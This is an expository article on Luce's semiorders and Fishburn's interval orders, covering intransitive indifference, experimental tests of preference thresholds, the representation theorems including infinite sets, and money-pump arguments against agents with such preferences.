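# Fishburn's interval orders and intransitive indifference

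## Why indifference may not be transitive

An interval order is a pattern of preference that one can draw as intervals on a line, one for each option. The agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first option's interval lies wholly above the second's, and is indifferent between them when the intervals overlap. The mathematician Peter Fishburn worked out in 1970 which preferences can be drawn this way. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1956), had already described people who cannot tell small differences in value apart. Both theories drop the assumption, which most economists and decision theorists make without comment, that a person who is indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, must also be indifferent between a and c.

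### Preference, indifference and utility

Let x P y mean that the agent strictly prefers x to y, and x I y that the agent strictly prefers neither to the other. Indifference therefore includes both options the agent regards as exactly tied and options the agent cannot compare. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki 2010) builds a formal logic on the same definition. Fishburn's survey *Utility Theory* (1968), which predates the work on interval orders, instead takes weak preference as the basic relation and uses "incomparable" only for options neither of which is weakly preferred to the other.

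A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. "Taller than" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either ranks one above the other or holds them exactly tied. They form a weak order if strict preference (P) and indifference (I) are both transitive and P never holds in both directions. The options can then be ranked from best to worst, with ties allowed.

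Weak orders matter because they are the preferences that ordinary utility can describe. On a finite set, let the utility u(x) be the number of options that the agent ranks below x. If x P y, then y and everything below y are below x, so u(x) is larger than u(y). If x I y, then u(x) = u(y) because I is transitive. Suppose the agent preferred y to some option z but did not prefer x to z. The agent cannot prefer z to x, because the agent would then also prefer y to x. Then x I z, which together with y I x gives y I z, contradicting the preference for y over z. So x and y have the same options below them. Suzuki traces the general theorem, which covers any set whose members one can list, to Georg Cantor in 1895.

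Conversely, suppose that each option x has a number u(x), with x P y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). If x I y, then neither number exceeds the other, so u(x) = u(y). If y I z as well, then u(y) = u(z), so u(x) = u(z) and x I z. Anyone who represents preferences this way therefore accepts transitive indifference, as does anyone who draws the indifference curves found in economics textbooks, each of which joins the bundles of goods that a consumer likes equally.

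### The 401 cups of coffee

The economist Armstrong denied in 1939 that indifference is always transitive, and Suzuki counts him among the first to do so. The best-known counterexample is Luce's, in which a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups of coffee, numbered 0 to 400, and cup i contains 1 + i/100 cubes of sugar, so cup 0 has one cube and cup 400 has five. Each cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, which is too little to taste, so the person is indifferent between each pair of neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, the person would also be indifferent between cups 0 and 400, but they prefer cup 0.

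This is a thought experiment, and Luce took it as evident that the person is indifferent between neighbouring cups. That is hard to dispute, because a defender of transitivity has to hold that, for at least one pair of neighbouring cups in the row, the person strictly prefers one to the other because of a hundredth of a sugar cube. Suzuki points out the similarity to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain at a time turns a heap into something that is not a heap. The coffee case is easier to resolve than the sorites, because giving up the transitivity of indifference removes the contradiction and leaves the rest of the description intact.

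The person may well want less sugar at every step and merely be unable to taste the difference, in which case labelling the cups might end the indifference. Luce's theory allows for this because it keeps a utility scale on which neighbouring cups can differ and adds a limit on which differences the person responds to.

### Luce's threshold

The idea of such a limit came from psychophysics. Gustav Fechner had studied the just noticeable difference, the smallest increase in a stimulus (a weight, say, or a brightness) that a subject recognises as an increase. Fechner's notion was statistical, and Luce wanted a counterpart for preferences that was not. In its simplest form the rule has one utility scale u and one fixed positive threshold:

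x P y exactly when u(x) − u(y) is greater than the threshold.

Suppose options a, b and c have utilities 10, 9.4 and 8.8, and the agent notices only differences in utility above a threshold of 1. The gap between a and b is 0.6, as is the gap between b and c, so a I b and b I c. But the gap between a and c is 1.2, so a P c.

The coffee example works the same way. If utility falls by 0.01 with each cup and the threshold is again 1, the person is indifferent between cup 0 and every cup up to cup 100, where the gap is exactly 1, and strictly prefers cup 0 to every cup from 101 onwards. The person strictly prefers cup 1 only to the cups from 102 onwards. So although the person is indifferent between cups 0 and 1, the two compare differently with cup 101.

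Strict preference is still transitive. If u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than the threshold, and u(y) exceeds u(z) by more than the threshold, then u(x) exceeds u(z) by more than twice the threshold, so x P z. An agent who follows the rule can never prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Writers who speak of "intransitive preferences" often mean such cycles, which are different from the intransitive indifference Luce described.

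The threshold also changes what the utility numbers mean. In the ordinary theory only their order counts, and 10, 9.4 and 9.2 would do just as well as 10, 9.4 and 8.8. Under the threshold rule the first set of numbers describes a different person, who is indifferent between a and c because the gap has shrunk to 0.8. (Multiplying all the utilities and the threshold by the same positive number still changes nothing.)

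Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that on a finite set the rule with a constant threshold describes exactly the preferences known as semiorders. Fishburn's interval orders generalise semiorders by allowing unequal thresholds. Since one can choose a threshold smaller than the smallest gap between two different utilities, every weak order on a finite set is a semiorder, which matters a good deal for the experiments.

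### Do people's choices call for a threshold?

In his survey, Fishburn distinguished between transitivity as advice and transitivity as a prediction. A person may adopt it as a rule of consistency, and whether breaking the rule exposes anyone to exploitation is a separate question. A psychologist may instead ask whether people obey it. Opinion on this was divided in the 1960s. Roberts (1969), in *On Nontransitive Indifference*, started from the observation that people's indifference is typically not transitive. But Fishburn cited three experimental studies in support of transitivity, one with Luce as an author, and one set of results that cast some doubt on it for options that differ in several respects.

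Any test is difficult because people change their answers. Someone offered the same two gambles ten times may choose the first gamble six times and the second four times. In 1959, Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak considered treating every such reversal as indifference, but warned that indifference would then probably turn up everywhere. Another interpretation is that the person has a consistent ranking at each moment, but the ranking changes. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober tested a version of this second interpretation in an experiment that required people to choose one gamble or the other. Such a design can reveal little about indifference because participants have no way to express it.

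Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, therefore added a third answer. Participants could choose either of two gambles or say they were indifferent. According to the documentation of the data, *regenwetter2012*, there were three sets of five gambles. Each participant judged all ten pairs in each set 45 times. The researchers hypothesized that participants consult a weak order at every choice, though not always the same one. The probability of answering "indifferent" for a pair is then the total probability of the weak orders in which the two gambles tie. The choices fitted this model, even though the gambles came from a type of experiment that psychologists had long used to provoke intransitive choices. They concluded that work on new intransitive theories was not worth the effort.

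The model restricts the possible rates of "indifferent" answers. Any weak order that ties a with b and b with c also ties a with c, so the rate for a and c must be at least the rate for a and b plus the rate for b and c, minus 1. Luce's agent with utilities 10, 9.4 and 8.8 would always answer "indifferent" for a and b and for b and c, but never for a and c. The model would fail because it requires a rate of at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for a and c, and the agent's rate would be 0. The experiment could therefore in principle have detected a fixed threshold.

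Shifting weak orders can produce choices that look like intransitive indifference. Suppose a person ties a with b above c on 40 per cent of occasions, ranks a above b and c, which are tied, on another 40 per cent, and ties all three on the remaining 20 per cent. Over 45 repetitions we should expect about 27 answers of "indifferent" for a and b, 27 for b and c, and only 9 for a and c, with a chosen over c the other 36 times. The majority answers are a I b, b I c and a P c, as in Luce's theory, even though the person's indifference was transitive on every occasion. A table of majority choices is therefore poor evidence for a threshold.

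The good fit of the weak orders is weak evidence against a threshold. Every weak order is also a semiorder, so a model in which people's preferences shift among semiorders fits whenever the weak-order model does, and the only reason to prefer the weak-order model is that it is simpler. An agent with a threshold also behaves just like an agent without one if all the options lie further apart than the threshold, and five gambles form a much coarser series than Luce's 401 cups of coffee. A test of Luce's theory would need a chain of options separated by very small steps, and it would need to let people report indifference, as Regenwetter and Davis-Stober did.

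Michael Birnbaum contrasts two assumptions about where the variation comes from. One is that people draw a fresh ranking for each choice. The other, his own, is that a person holds one set of preferences throughout a block of trials and makes random errors in reporting them. On his assumption, the rates in the example above, 60, 60 and 20 per cent, could come from Luce's agent if the agent answered wrongly 40 per cent of the time on each of the first two pairs and 20 per cent of the time on the third. Those error rates are high. The agent can pass as a person with shifting weak orders only if the three error rates add up to at least 100 per cent, so the two accounts can be distinguished when people are reasonably careful.

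Direct tests of shifting semiorders have been slow to arrive, although the chapter *Ternary Paired Comparisons Induced by Semi- or Interval Order Preferences* (2011) had already considered experiments with three possible answers for such preferences. Part of the reason is that testing such a model requires a list of the inequalities its choice probabilities must satisfy, and this list grows quickly with the number of options. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) gives more compact descriptions for several kinds of order, but the one for semiorders is still excessively large, and the paper leaves experiments with more options to future work.

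Later experiments have mostly compared weak orders with lexicographic semiorders, which, despite their name, need not be semiorders in Luce's sense. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), in *Individual differences in the algebraic structure of preferences*, again let people answer "indifferent", and varied the stimuli, the display and the time pressure. Weak orders best described a majority of the participants, and lexicographic semiorders a substantial minority. Amos Tversky tested lexicographic semiorders in 1969 by offering people five lotteries, a to e, in which the chance of winning rose by 1/24 at each step while the prize fell. Someone who ignores differences in probability of up to 2/24 and then goes by the prize will choose a over b and b over d, but will choose d over a because their probabilities differ by 3/24. No single utility scale with Luce's threshold can generate this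 cycle of strict preferences. The threshold in a lexicographic semiorder applies to one attribute of the options, and evidence for it supports Luce's general idea that people overlook small differences but contradicts his rule.

The evidence for cycles is also disputed. Tversky found significant violations of transitivity in five of the eight people he selected for his main experiment, but a corrected analysis in 1985 found them in only one. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications. A model that allows cycles fitted best for two-thirds of the participants for whom the paper's models made predictions. For about a fifth of all participants, a model in which people weigh the difference in probability against the difference in prize fitted significantly better than one with a threshold. Some people may therefore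 choose in cycles without having a threshold.

The most recent of these studies, Dohmen and Gerasimou's *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2025), returns to Davidson and Marschak's worry. It showed 308 people in Britain and Germany fifteen menus of lotteries, five times each, and let them put off a choice at a small expected cost. About a quarter made all 75 decisions consistently with some weak order, and roughly half of these revealed at least one genuine tie. Some of what looks like inconsistency is therefore ordinary, transitive indifference. Practice removed some more of it, and by the last round 57.5 per cent chose as if from a strict ranking, nearly twice the share in the first. Luce's agent, however, would not have been among the consistent quarter. Dohmen and Gerasimou's transitivity condition requires that someone willing to take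 c when the alternative is b, and b when the alternative is a, also be willing to take c when the alternative is a. If a, b and c have utilities of 10, 9.4 and 8.8 and the threshold is 1, the agent refuses c when the alternative is a, and so ends up in the same group as people who were merely careless.

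## Fishburn's interval orders and how they differ from semiorders

Luce's rule applies one threshold to every comparison, but a person may know some options much better than others. Suppose someone looking for a flat has visited flats a, b and c, and prefers a to b, b to c and a to c. They know flat d only from a short advertisement. It might turn out better than a, worse than c or anything in between, so they have no preference between d and any of the other three. Intervals can represent these preferences if d gets a long one, but a single threshold cannot. Fishburn (1970), in *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals*, worked out which preferences can be represented by intervals of unequal length.

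### Two axioms

Say that x beats y when x P y. Then P is an interval order if it meets two conditions:

1. No option beats itself.
2. If x P y and z P w, then x P w or z P y.

The second condition requires that anyone who prefers A to B and C to D also prefers A to D, C to B, or both. A person violates it if they prefer a long seaside holiday to a short one, and a long mountain holiday to a short one, but have no preference between any seaside holiday and any mountain holiday. Mathematicians call this pattern "2+2" because it consists of two unconnected chains of two options each.

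The two conditions together make strict preference transitive. If x P y and y P z, the second condition gives either x P z or y P y, and the first excludes y P y. So an agent whose preferences form an interval order has no cycles of strict preference.

Preferences that come from intervals satisfy both conditions. No option is preferred to itself, because l(x) is never greater than r(x). Now suppose that x P y and z P w, so that l(x) > r(y) and l(z) > r(w). If l(x) ≥ l(z), then l(x) > r(w), so x P w. Otherwise, l(z) > l(x) > r(y), so z P y.

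Fishburn proved the converse, that every preference relation on a finite or countable set that meets the two conditions has an interval representation. The result also appeared in his 1970 book on utility theory. His survey *Intransitive Indifference in Preference Theory*, published the same year, covered the consequences of intransitive indifference for consumer theory, expected utility and social choice. According to *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, a more general result that Ducamp and Falmagne published in 1969 contains the finite theorem, which Mirkin discovered independently in 1972. Isaak, in *Interval order representation via shortest paths*, goes back further, to 1914 work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, which Fishburn and Monjardet (1992) discussed in *Norbert Wiener on the theory of measurement (1914, 1915, 1921)*.

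### From preferences to intervals

For a finite set, the proof of the converse gives a method for finding the intervals. The version here is close to the one in *Finding a Representation of an Interval Order*, a section of the textbook *Applied Combinatorics*.

Let D(x) be the set of options that x beats. These sets are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other. Otherwise there would be options x and z such that x beats some y that z does not beat, and z beats some w that x does not beat, which the second condition forbids.

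We can therefore arrange the distinct sets from smallest to largest and number them from 0. Let l(x) be the number of the set D(x), and let r(x) be the highest value of l(z) among the options z that do not beat x. Since x does not beat itself, r(x) is at least l(x), so the two numbers form an interval.

It remains to check that x P y exactly when l(x) is greater than r(y). If x does not beat y, then x is one of the options that count towards r(y), so r(y) is at least l(x). If x does beat y, take any option z that does not beat y. Then y belongs to D(x) but not to D(z), so D(z) is the smaller of the two nested sets and l(z) is less than l(x). This holds for every such z, so r(y) is less than l(x).

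For the four flats the recipe gives:

| Flat | Flats it beats | l | Flats that do not beat it | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 2 | a, b, c, d | 2 | [2, 2] |
| b | c | 1 | b, c, d | 1 | [1, 1] |
| c | none | 0 | c, d | 0 | [0, 0] |
| d | none | 0 | a, b, c, d | 2 | [0, 2] |

The three flats the person has visited get single points, and d gets an interval that contains all three. Flats c and d have the same lower endpoint because the person prefers neither to any other flat. Their upper endpoints differ because the person prefers a and b to c but not to d. In general, the recipe gives two options the same interval exactly when they are equivalent (x E y), meaning they have the same strict preference relations to every option.

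No other representation uses fewer different endpoints. In any representation, two options with the same lower endpoint beat the same options, so it needs at least as many lower endpoints as there are different sets D(x), and the recipe uses no more than that. The recipe also reveals when preferences do not form an interval order. *Applied Combinatorics* works through an example with ten options and five nested sets, then deletes one preference. One option now beats only two others, while another beats only a third option. Neither set contains the other, so the four options that form a 2+2 pattern can be read directly from the sets.

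Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006), in *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds*, put the interval rule in a form that makes its relation to Luce's plain. Treat the lower endpoint as the option's utility and the length of the interval as its threshold. Then

x P y exactly when l(x) − l(y) is greater than r(y) − l(y).

This is Luce's rule with a separate threshold for each option. In the flats example, the utilities of a, b, c and d are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and their thresholds are 0, 0, 0 and 2. Aleskerov and colleagues show that if the threshold can depend on both options being compared, the rule can represent any preferences on a countable set that contain no cycles, including the holiday preferences, so it excludes only preferences with cycles.

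### The extra condition for a semiorder

A semiorder meets the two conditions for an interval order and a third:

3. If x P y and y P z, then every option w satisfies x P w or w P z.

The person's preferences among the flats violate the semiorder condition. The person prefers a to b and b to c, but does not prefer a to d or d to c. Mathematicians call this pattern "3+1", in which a person ranks three options in a chain and is indifferent between each of them and a fourth.

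No constant threshold fits the flats. If the threshold is t, then a P b and b P c mean that a's utility exceeds b's by more than t and b's exceeds c's by more than t, so the utilities of a and c are more than 2t apart. But indifference holds between d and each of them, so d's utility is within t of both, and the utilities of a and c are at most 2t apart, which is a contradiction.

Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, proved that on a finite set the three conditions are also sufficient for Luce's rule, with the threshold set at 1. These conditions simplify the axioms Luce had given two years earlier. Luce had also assigned numbers to semiorders but, as Scott and Suppes point out, had not shown that one fixed numerical rule works for all of them.

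Their proof builds the scale one option at a time. Isaak gives a shorter proof that asks whether a set of inequalities has a solution. Each strict preference x P y requires u(x) − u(y) to be more than 1, and each indifference x I y requires u(x) and u(y) to differ by at most 1. A finite list of such requirements has a solution unless some of them form a loop in which the changes in utility cannot add up to zero. In the flats example, utility falls by more than 1 from a to b and again from b to c. The steps from c to d and from d back to a are indifferences, so each can raise utility by at most 1, which is too little to return it to its starting value. Isaak shows that the shortest loop of this kind always contains a 2+2 or a 3+1 pattern. Preferences that satisfy all three conditions contain neither pattern, so the utilities exist.

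The second and third conditions do not imply each other. The flats satisfy the second but not the third. The holidays contain no chain of three, so they satisfy the third trivially, but they violate the second.

The structures also differ in how many members of a chain of strict preferences a single option can be indifferent to. In a weak order the limit is one, because indifference is transitive. In a semiorder the limit is two. An interval order has no limit, so a fifth, sixth and seventh flat that the person had visited and ranked could all be indifferent to d.

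Whether preferences form an interval order or a semiorder depends only on how the options compare in groups of four, so both theories are easy to check once the preferences are known. With three options or fewer, every interval order is a semiorder. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* cites counts of 207 interval orders on four options, of which 183 are semiorders. The other 24 all have the same structure as the flats example, since there are four choices for the option in d's place and six ways to rank the other three.

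### Thresholds that vary within a semiorder

It would be natural to conclude that an agent whose threshold varies has an interval order and not a semiorder. Often this is wrong. Suppose that someone notices a difference only if the better option is worth over 10 per cent more than the worse one. An option worth 100 then has the interval [100, 110], and an option worth 1,000 has the interval [1000, 1100], which is ten times as long. Yet x P y exactly when u(x) is greater than 1.1 × u(y), and taking logarithms turns this into

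log u(x) − log u(y) is greater than log 1.1.

The logarithm of u is a utility scale with a constant threshold, so these preferences form a semiorder.

An agent's interval order can fail to be a semiorder only if one option's interval lies strictly inside another's. Suppose x P y and y P z, but some option w violates the third condition, so that x does not beat w and w does not beat z. Because x does not beat w, r(w) is at least l(x), which is greater than r(y). Because w does not beat z, l(w) is at most r(z), which is less than l(y). Therefore w's interval extends beyond y's at both ends. This never happens in the 10 per cent example, because the option with the higher lower endpoint always has the higher upper endpoint.

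The nesting must also be unavoidable. If there are only two options, with intervals [0, 3] and [1, 2], one interval lies inside the other, but the agent is indifferent between the options, so two equal intervals would represent the preferences just as well. Flat d, however, has to overlap both a and c, which lie on either side of b with gaps between, so every representation puts b strictly inside d. To show that someone has an interval order and not a semiorder, an experimenter would therefore need to find three options that the person ranks and a fourth, like d, that the person does not rank against any of them. Evidence that people overlook larger differences when more is at stake would not be enough.

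Pouzet and Zaguia (2017), in *Interval Orders, Semiorders and Ordered Groups*, proved that every interval order is a semiorder if options can be added and subtracted like sums of money and adding the same option to both sides of a comparison never changes the preference.

The 10 per cent example also suggests that the lengths of intervals mean little. A threshold that grows with value and one that stays constant produced the same preferences, so we could not work out from any set of choices which the person "really" has. Only the order of the endpoints matters. If we stretch or compress parts of the line without changing that order, the same intervals overlap and the preferences stay the same. We can even change the interval of flat a from [2, 2] to [2, 50] without changing the others. Flat a still beats b and c and still overlaps d, but its interval is now 24 times as long as d's, even though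 the person has visited a. It also means nothing that a, b and c came out as single points. According to *Interval Orders*, another section of *Applied Combinatorics*, every interval order has a representation in which all the intervals have positive length and no two endpoints coincide.

The length of an interval therefore does not measure how unsure someone is about an option. Because d contains b in every representation, that containment is a fact about the person's preferences, but how much longer d is than b depends on the representation chosen.

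### Infinite sets

Economists often want to allow for infinitely many options. Fishburn's theorem still holds for countable sets, whose members one can list as first, second, third and so on. Numbering the sets D(x) from smallest to largest may no longer work, because there may be infinitely many of them between any two. But we can define l(x) as a sum, adding 1/2 if x beats the first option on the list, 1/4 if it beats the second, 1/8 if it beats the third, and so on. Aleskerov and colleagues use this sum to find utilities for rankings without ties, and it also works for lower endpoints. Let r(x) be the smallest number that is at least as great as l(z) for every z that does not beat x. If x beats y, and y is, say, the third option on the list, then l(z) is at least 1/8 less than l(x) for every z that does not beat y. So r(y) is also at least 1/8 less than l(x), and the rest of the finite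 proof still works.

The theorem of Scott and Suppes does not extend in the same way. Aleskerov and colleagues give a counterexample from Fishburn's 1985 book on interval orders. The options are the natural numbers and a top option. The agent prefers one number to another if it is greater by more than 1, and prefers the top option to every number. These preferences form a semiorder. Since the agent is indifferent between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3 but prefers 3 to 1, a constant threshold t would have to be positive. The agent also prefers 5 to 3, 7 to 5 and so on, and each step adds more than t to the utility. The top option's utility must exceed that of every number, so it would have to be infinite.

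Unequal intervals avoid the difficulty because they can shrink. The number 0 can have the interval [0, 1/2], 1 the interval [1/2, 3/4], 2 the interval [3/4, 7/8], and so on, each half as long as the one before, with the top option at 1. The intervals of neighbouring numbers touch, so those numbers are indifferent, while numbers further apart are not. The top option lies above them all. No interval lies strictly inside another, and on countable sets this property characterizes semiorders. Aleskerov and colleagues consider it, rather than a constant threshold, the right way to describe semiorders on infinite sets. They also report Beja and Gilboa's necessary and sufficient condition for a semiorder with intransitive indifference on a countable set to have a constant threshold. The condition is that every infinite sequence of options in which each beats the one before eventually beats any given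 option, and every infinite sequence in which each loses to the one before eventually loses to any given option.

On uncountable sets, some interval orders cannot be represented by intervals on the real line, even intervals of unequal length. Suppose someone chooses between sums of money, which can be any real number, each with or without a free pen. They always prefer more money, and they prefer to have the pen when the sums are equal. This is a ranking without ties, so it is an interval order. For each sum, the interval for "with pen" must lie above the interval for "without pen", which leaves a gap between them, and the gaps for different sums do not overlap. Every gap contains a fraction. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many sums, so the gaps cannot all fit on the line. Intransitive indifference does not cause this failure, and the same preferences have no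 ordinary utility function either.

To exclude such cases, Aleskerov and colleagues also require a countable set of reference options such that, whenever x beats y, one of them beats y and beats only options that x beats. In an interval representation, the lower endpoint of that reference option lies above the interval of y and no higher than the lower endpoint of x. Together with the two axioms, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a representation by closed intervals, which include their endpoints. Fishburn had published a more complicated set of conditions in 1973. Fishburn's *Ordinal measurement* notes that some uncountable sets that fail the condition can still be represented by intervals that leave out one or both endpoints.

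## Can an agent with intransitive indifference be exploited?

Intervals can represent a person's preferences even if acting on those preferences would be foolish. Philosophers usually test for this with a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept for free. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 because the pay is much higher. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20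 for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate has the original offer back and is $60 poorer.

### Why the pump needs a cycle

A candidate who recognizes the dean's plan can stop trading. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this objection in 2020 with a money pump in which the agent pays first. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and currently holds a. It knows that it will receive up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series.

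1. Pay a small fee and keep a.
2. Swap a for b.
3. Swap a for c.

The agent reasons backwards. It would accept the last offer, because it prefers c to a. Refusing b would therefore leave it with c, so it would accept b. Refusing to pay the fee would then leave it with b, and it prefers a minus the fee to b. So it pays, although it could have kept a for free by refusing all three offers. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty avoids backward reasoning by starting the agent with one item of each kind, so that each swap improves its holdings whatever it decides about the others.

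All these pumps need a cycle of strict preferences. Some theorists defend such cycles. Fishburn (1991), in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, noted that many economists and decision theorists insist on transitivity as the basis of rational choice, and that even behavioural decision theorists often attribute intransitive preferences to faulty experiments or sloppy choices. He surveyed models that allow intransitive preferences in consumer theory, game theory, choices over time and choices under risk. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. An agent whose preferences form an interval order has no strict cycles, so it does not need this defence. If x P y, then l(x) is greater than r(y), which is at least l(y), so every strictly preferred trade raises the lower endpoint of what the agent holds. Such trades can never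 return the agent to its starting point, or lead it to anything to which it strictly prefers its starting point.

Foresight does not change this. Suppose the agent accepts an offer only if it strictly prefers the final holding it would get by accepting to the one it would get by declining. Then the lower endpoint of its final holding is at least as high as that of the option it would have kept by declining every offer.

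### Free swaps

The exploiter must therefore use the indifference. Take Luce's agent again, with a threshold of 1 and utilities of 10, 9.4 and 8.8 for a, b and c, so that a I b, b I c and a P c. The exploiter offers to swap a for b and then b for c for free, and finally sells a back. The agent prefers a to c by 1.2, 0.2 more than the threshold, so it will pay any fee worth less than 0.2. If the fee is 0.1, the agent has lost 1.1 after eleven rounds, so it strictly prefers its original position to its current one.

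The purchase at the end of each round is the only trade the agent strictly prefers to make. It has no reason to make the two free swaps, though it has no strict preference against them either. Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, so this pump is not forcing. But free swaps between indifferent options can still harm an agent with a threshold, whereas an agent with transitive indifference can safely accept any number of them because all those options have the same utility. The exploiter would not need b and c, and could ask for 0.1 again and again, since the agent with a threshold is indifferent between paying 0.1 and not paying it. To be safe, this agent needs a policy for what to do when it is indifferent, in addition to its preferences.

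The simplest policy is for the agent to trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This keeps it safe, by the earlier argument about lower endpoints, but can make it miss opportunities. If it holds c and someone offers to swap c for b and then b for a, it refuses the first swap and keeps c, so it never gets a.

Gustafsson defends a more flexible rule, "precautionary backward induction". It forbids an answer to an offer if some possible outcome of that answer is worse than some possible outcome of the other answer, and no possible outcome of the other answer is worse than any of its own. "Worse" means strictly dispreferred, and a possible outcome is one the agent could reach by later choices that the rule permits. An agent that holds a, and knows that swapping it for b will bring an offer of c, must refuse b, because accepting might leave it with c, which is worse than a,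 and could not leave it with anything better than a. An agent that holds c, and knows that swapping it for b will bring an offer of a, must accept b, because it might then get a and could not end up with anything worse than c.

This rule protects every agent whose preferences form an interval order, if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance and chance plays no part. We can show this by working backwards from the last offer, calling an outcome open if the agent could still reach it through choices the rule permits.

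At every stage, the agent is indifferent between all the open outcomes. To see why, suppose it is indifferent between all the outcomes open after it accepts some offer, and between all those open after it declines. Suppose also that the rule permits both answers and that some x after accepting beats some y after declining. Then some z after declining must beat some w after accepting, or the rule would forbid declining. By Fishburn's condition for interval orders, if x P y and z P w, then x P w or z P y. Either would be a strict preference between two outcomes that follow the same answer, which contradicts the first assumption. The same reasoning applies if an outcome after declining beats one after accepting.

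Let k be the option that the agent keeps by declining everything. At every stage, some open outcome has a lower endpoint of at least l(k). This could fail only where the rule forbids declining. In that case, the agent strictly prefers some outcome x that is open after accepting to some outcome y that is open after declining, so l(x) is greater than r(y). The agent is indifferent between all the outcomes open after declining, so r(y) is at least as high as each of their lower endpoints. Accepting therefore raises the highest lower endpoint. Since the agent is indifferent between the outcome with the highest lower endpoint and every other open outcome, the upper endpoints of the others are also at least l(k). The agent therefore cannot strictly prefer k to anything it ends up with.

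The guarantee covers only a single series of offers, and even within one the agent may lose an amount too small for a strict preference. If the exploiter announces the eleven rounds one at a time, an agent that accepts whatever the rule permits can still lose 1.1. Refusing every trade it does not strictly prefer would prevent this too, but the agent would miss some opportunities.

### Small bonuses

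An exploiter could also try to turn indifference into strict preference by adding a small bonus to each swap. This would work if any bonus, however small, broke the agent's indifference. The exploiter could pay the agent a cent to swap a for b and another cent to swap b for c, and then charge more than two cents to swap c back for a.

Luce's agent does not trade so easily. Suppose that bonuses add to utility. The agent will trade a for b only if b and the bonus are together worth more than 11, so the bonus must exceed 1.6. Trading b for c takes another bonus of more than 1.6. The agent's c and bonuses are then worth more than 12 in total, so it will not pay to give them up for a, which is worth 10. If it can keep the bonuses and trade only c for a, it will pay a fee of less than 0.2, but the exploiter has already given it bonuses worth more than 3.2.

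Gustafsson's book contains a version of this argument that makes options slightly worse instead of slightly better. It assumes that someone who is indifferent between two options strictly prefers either of them to a slightly worse version of the other. He concedes that this is itself a special case of transitivity, so a critic of transitivity has little reason to accept it. His answer is that an agent whose indifference survives small losses is open to a different pump, which he designed for agents that cannot compare their options. The agent holds a and again knows that accepting any offer will end the series:

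1. Keep a for a small fee.
2. Keep a for a larger fee.
3. Swap a for b.
4. Swap a for b and pay a fee.

The agent follows the precautionary rule. It might accept or refuse the last offer, since it is indifferent between having a and having b minus the fee. Refusing b at the third offer could therefore leave it with b minus the fee, which is worse than b, and could not leave it with anything better than b. So it would accept b. At the second offer, it would be choosing between having b and having a minus the larger fee, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could thus lead it to pay the larger fee and could not leave it better off, so it pays the small fee.

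This pump cannot work against an agent whose preferences form an interval order. For it to work, the agent must strictly prefer a without a fee to a with the larger fee, and b without a fee to b with the smaller fee. It must also have no preference between a without a fee and b with the smaller fee, or between b without a fee and a with the larger fee. This is the 2+2 pattern in the example of the seaside and mountain holidays, and Fishburn's condition excludes it. Luce's agent is indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, because b's utility is close to that of both a and c. But a deduction from b large enough for the agent to notice would bring b's utility below 8.4, and the agent would then strictly prefer a.

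### Gustafsson's lotteries

A more serious argument replaces the options with lotteries. It goes back to a 1987 paper by G. F. Schumm, who used options with three attributes. In each attribute there were three items with the pattern a I b, b I c and a P c, and Schumm combined them so that the resulting bundles formed a strict cycle. Sven Ove Hansson and Gustafsson objected that few people have the same intransitive pattern three times over. In *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences* (2010), Gustafsson therefore used a single set of three options and distributed them over three possible states of the world:

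| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | a | b | c |
| L2 | b | c | a |
| L3 | c | a | b |

The states have positive probability, and the agent's choice of lottery does not affect which one occurs. Gustafsson adds a dominance principle, which requires the agent to strictly prefer lottery A to lottery B if A's outcome is at least as preferred as B's in every state and strictly preferred in at least one state of positive probability.

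In state 1, L2 gives the agent b where L1 gives a, and in state 2 it gives c where L1 gives b. The agent is indifferent to both changes. In state 3, L2 gives a where L1 gives c, and the agent strictly prefers a. So it must prefer L2 to L1. In the same way, it must prefer L3 to L2 because of state 2, and L1 to L3 because of state 1. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the exploiter can use the pump that takes the payment first. Gustafsson still relies on this argument in his 2022 book because it does not assume that every small loss breaks an indifference.

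Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, doubts that the exploiter can always apply the dominance principle, without disputing the principle itself. The exploiter cannot control what probabilities the agent assigns to the states. Even if a roulette wheel selects the state, the agent may not believe what the exploiter says about the wheel. If the agent gives state 1 a probability of zero, it no longer has to prefer L1 to L3, and the cycle disappears.

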